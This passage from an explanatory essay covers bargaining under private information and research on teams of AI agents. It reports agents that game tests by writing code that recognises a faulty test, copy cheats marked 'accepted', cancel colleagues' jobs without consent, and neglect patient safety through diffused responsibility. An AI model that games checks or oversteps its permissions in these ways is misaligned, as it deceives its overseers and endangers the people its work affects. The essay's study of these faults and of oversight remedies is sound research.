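The theorem assumes that each party's figure can fall anywhere in a range and that the two ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample with only two possible figures on each side. Adapted to the pumps, the seller's cost is either $410 or $440, and the buyer's value is either $400 or $430. A fixed price of $420, which either side may refuse, then leads to a sale whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

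Each firm must also be free to decline to take part after it learns its own figure. Earlier work had found efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but they can hold a firm to a deal it expects to lose from. Firms could in principle use such a procedure if they signed a framework contract before either knew its figures for the month. An outsider could also pay the firms to trade efficiently, but this would cost at least 1/6 on average, or about $17 a pump, which is as much as the trade itself is worth on average. A profit-maximizing broker that controls the channel makes matters worse. In the standard example, it allows trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, which halves the possible gains.

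The loss per trader shrinks towards zero as a market gains buyers and sellers, according to a textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*. The theorem therefore matters less to a manufacturer that can call for bids from many suppliers than to one that depends on a single source. The chapter also notes that the result can fail if the parties can vary the quantity continuously or if their information is correlated. Two firms that both watch the price of steel probably have correlated information.

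Finally, the 27/32 figure is based on the assumption that both sides reason their way to an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces this assumption with simpler reasoning. If both traders expect the other to name a random price, they bargain too hard and trade in 12.5% of cases instead of 28%. If each expects the other to reason that way, they bargain less hard and trade in about 35%.

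*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading language models on a similar task, in 15,000 negotiations where each model had a private price limit. The models made binding offers through structured commands, separate from their chat, so a remark about a price couldn't be mistaken for an offer. Even the strongest models left some gains from trade unrealised. The most successful model opened far from its limit, then conceded enough to reach a deal, and it got both the largest share of the gains and the most deals. A model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures, so telling an agent to be accommodating may not help. The theorem can't explain the whole loss, since models also make mistakes such as accepting a price beyond their own limit.

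### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents can also coordinate badly for reasons other than private information. In three studies from the autumn of 2026, agents could exchange messages without difficulty but often worked together badly.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single "coordinator" agent that serves all the users. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios in which the users shared something that couldn't satisfy everyone, such as a budget or a calendar. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the team's agents could message each other.

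| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

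In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed. In the computing-budget task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to 16. Some other models' agents cancelled or shrank their colleagues' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

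Delivery was part of the assistants' problem. The request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had it in view when it committed to the order in only 47–67%. With a technical rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the rule.

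Other settings needed different changes. Teams sharing the computing budget improved when an extra agent directed the work, although the largest teams still did worse than the coordinator. At the clinic, giving every agent three instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients any substitute for a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's teams to 95%, above the coordinator. Separate agents can therefore do very well, but someone has to know which instructions they are missing.

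### When nobody checks the whole job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent running on the same model. In the main experiment, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight others. The job was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how to balance the two targets.

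The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the software caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two of the models and five or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a firm can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or from one task.

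Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the plain team, averaged over the models, and how much of that improvement the three behaviours statistically account for.

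| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programming agents, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

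The explanation is convincing for the sepsis task but weaker elsewhere. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. A language model classified the behaviours from the agents' transcripts, so some labels may be wrong.

The pump order could fail in a similar way. The sales agent may find that this customer has never bought motors, the carrier's agent may detect that the pallets are unusually light, and the purchasing agent may check only the price and the date. Each agent does its own job correctly, but the factory gets 500 pumps that it can't run.

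### How an accepted cheat spreads

Good connections can also spread bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all preregistered, meaning that the design and analysis were fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

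When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

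Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents each, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of the agents were cheating. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the overall rate stayed at 12%. In a separate team experiment, warnings worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unmarked, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

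Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and agents may differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating in the networks didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the model and the task. But Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label in the record, so the comparison between labels is strong evidence that acceptance itself encourages copying.

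### What carries over to separate firms?

None of the three studies involved firms. The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* shared one goal and ran on one model. Vaid's agents also worked on common tasks under one set of instructions. *Worse Together* is closer to a network of firms because each agent served a different user. But those users had no contracts with each other, and the researchers could score the group as a whole, whereas a manufacturer and a supplier have no agreed measure of joint success.

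Separate ownership could make some of these problems worse. A supplier's agent that notices a problem in the manufacturer's order may have a financial reason to keep quiet, as well as a tendency to leave the problem to others. The most effective remedies may also be unavailable, because firms of equal standing are unlikely to let one agent overrule the rest or change any part of their systems. A dominant carmaker, however, might impose a similar arrangement on its suppliers.

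Other features of trade between firms should help. Contracts assign many duties explicitly, and buyers have good reason to inspect the goods they pay for. Firms also rarely see how their competitors' agents work, so cheating would have fewer ways to spread. The risk is greater on a shared marketplace or among one firm's agents. For example, a marketplace might mark orders as "shipped" when a supplier sends a dispatch notice, without waiting for the carrier to confirm. If other suppliers' agents can see that the marketplace accepts notices sent before the goods leave, they may start sending early notices too.

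The studies are therefore useful to networked enterprises mainly as a list of faults to test for. Their percentages don't predict how often a pump order will fail.

### Would a fourth level help?

A further level would need to cover at least what went wrong in these cases. It would need incentives, such as a pricing rule that rewards honest figures, or penalties and reputation, and it would have to make somebody with the authority to act on the joint result responsible for it. It would also need oversight by somebody able to inspect the agents' work, reverse a wrong acceptance and stop the agents if necessary. In one of Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also noted that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, so reversal helps, but checking before acceptance is still necessary.

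There is a reasonable case for treating trust and oversight as part of interoperability. Asuncion and van Sinderen found that some definitions of the pragmatic level already include trust and reputation, and firms' oversight rules can be incompatible just as their file formats can. If the supplier needs a manager's approval for every order above $250,000 and the manufacturer's agent cancels any order that isn't confirmed within a minute, large orders will fail whenever approval takes longer than that. Software could detect this conflict in advance if both firms published their rules in a common form. If the standards left such rules out, each pair of partners would have to work them out again.

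One reason to call it governance is that somebody has to choose the rules, and the choice makes some parties better off than others. Better messages can't remove the conflict in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The parties have to give up some trades, find a subsidy or accept being bound to deals they may regret. Kampik and colleagues use "governance" for defining how agents should act and how the frameworks that govern them should be designed and evolve, and they stress that no one on the web can control all the agents centrally. Separating governance from interoperability also helps describe Vaid's networks accurately, because the cheat spread through agents that exchanged work very effectively. If "interoperable" also meant "well governed", an engineer might try to solve such a problem with better connections, which can make it worse.

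The second view seems better for choosing rules, and the first for how agents express and compare them. An electronic contract could have a field for the party that must check that the pumps will work in the factory, and both agents could read it before accepting the order. But the format can't determine which firm to name. The supplier knows more about the pumps and the manufacturer knows more about the factory, and whichever firm does the check will probably want to be paid for it.
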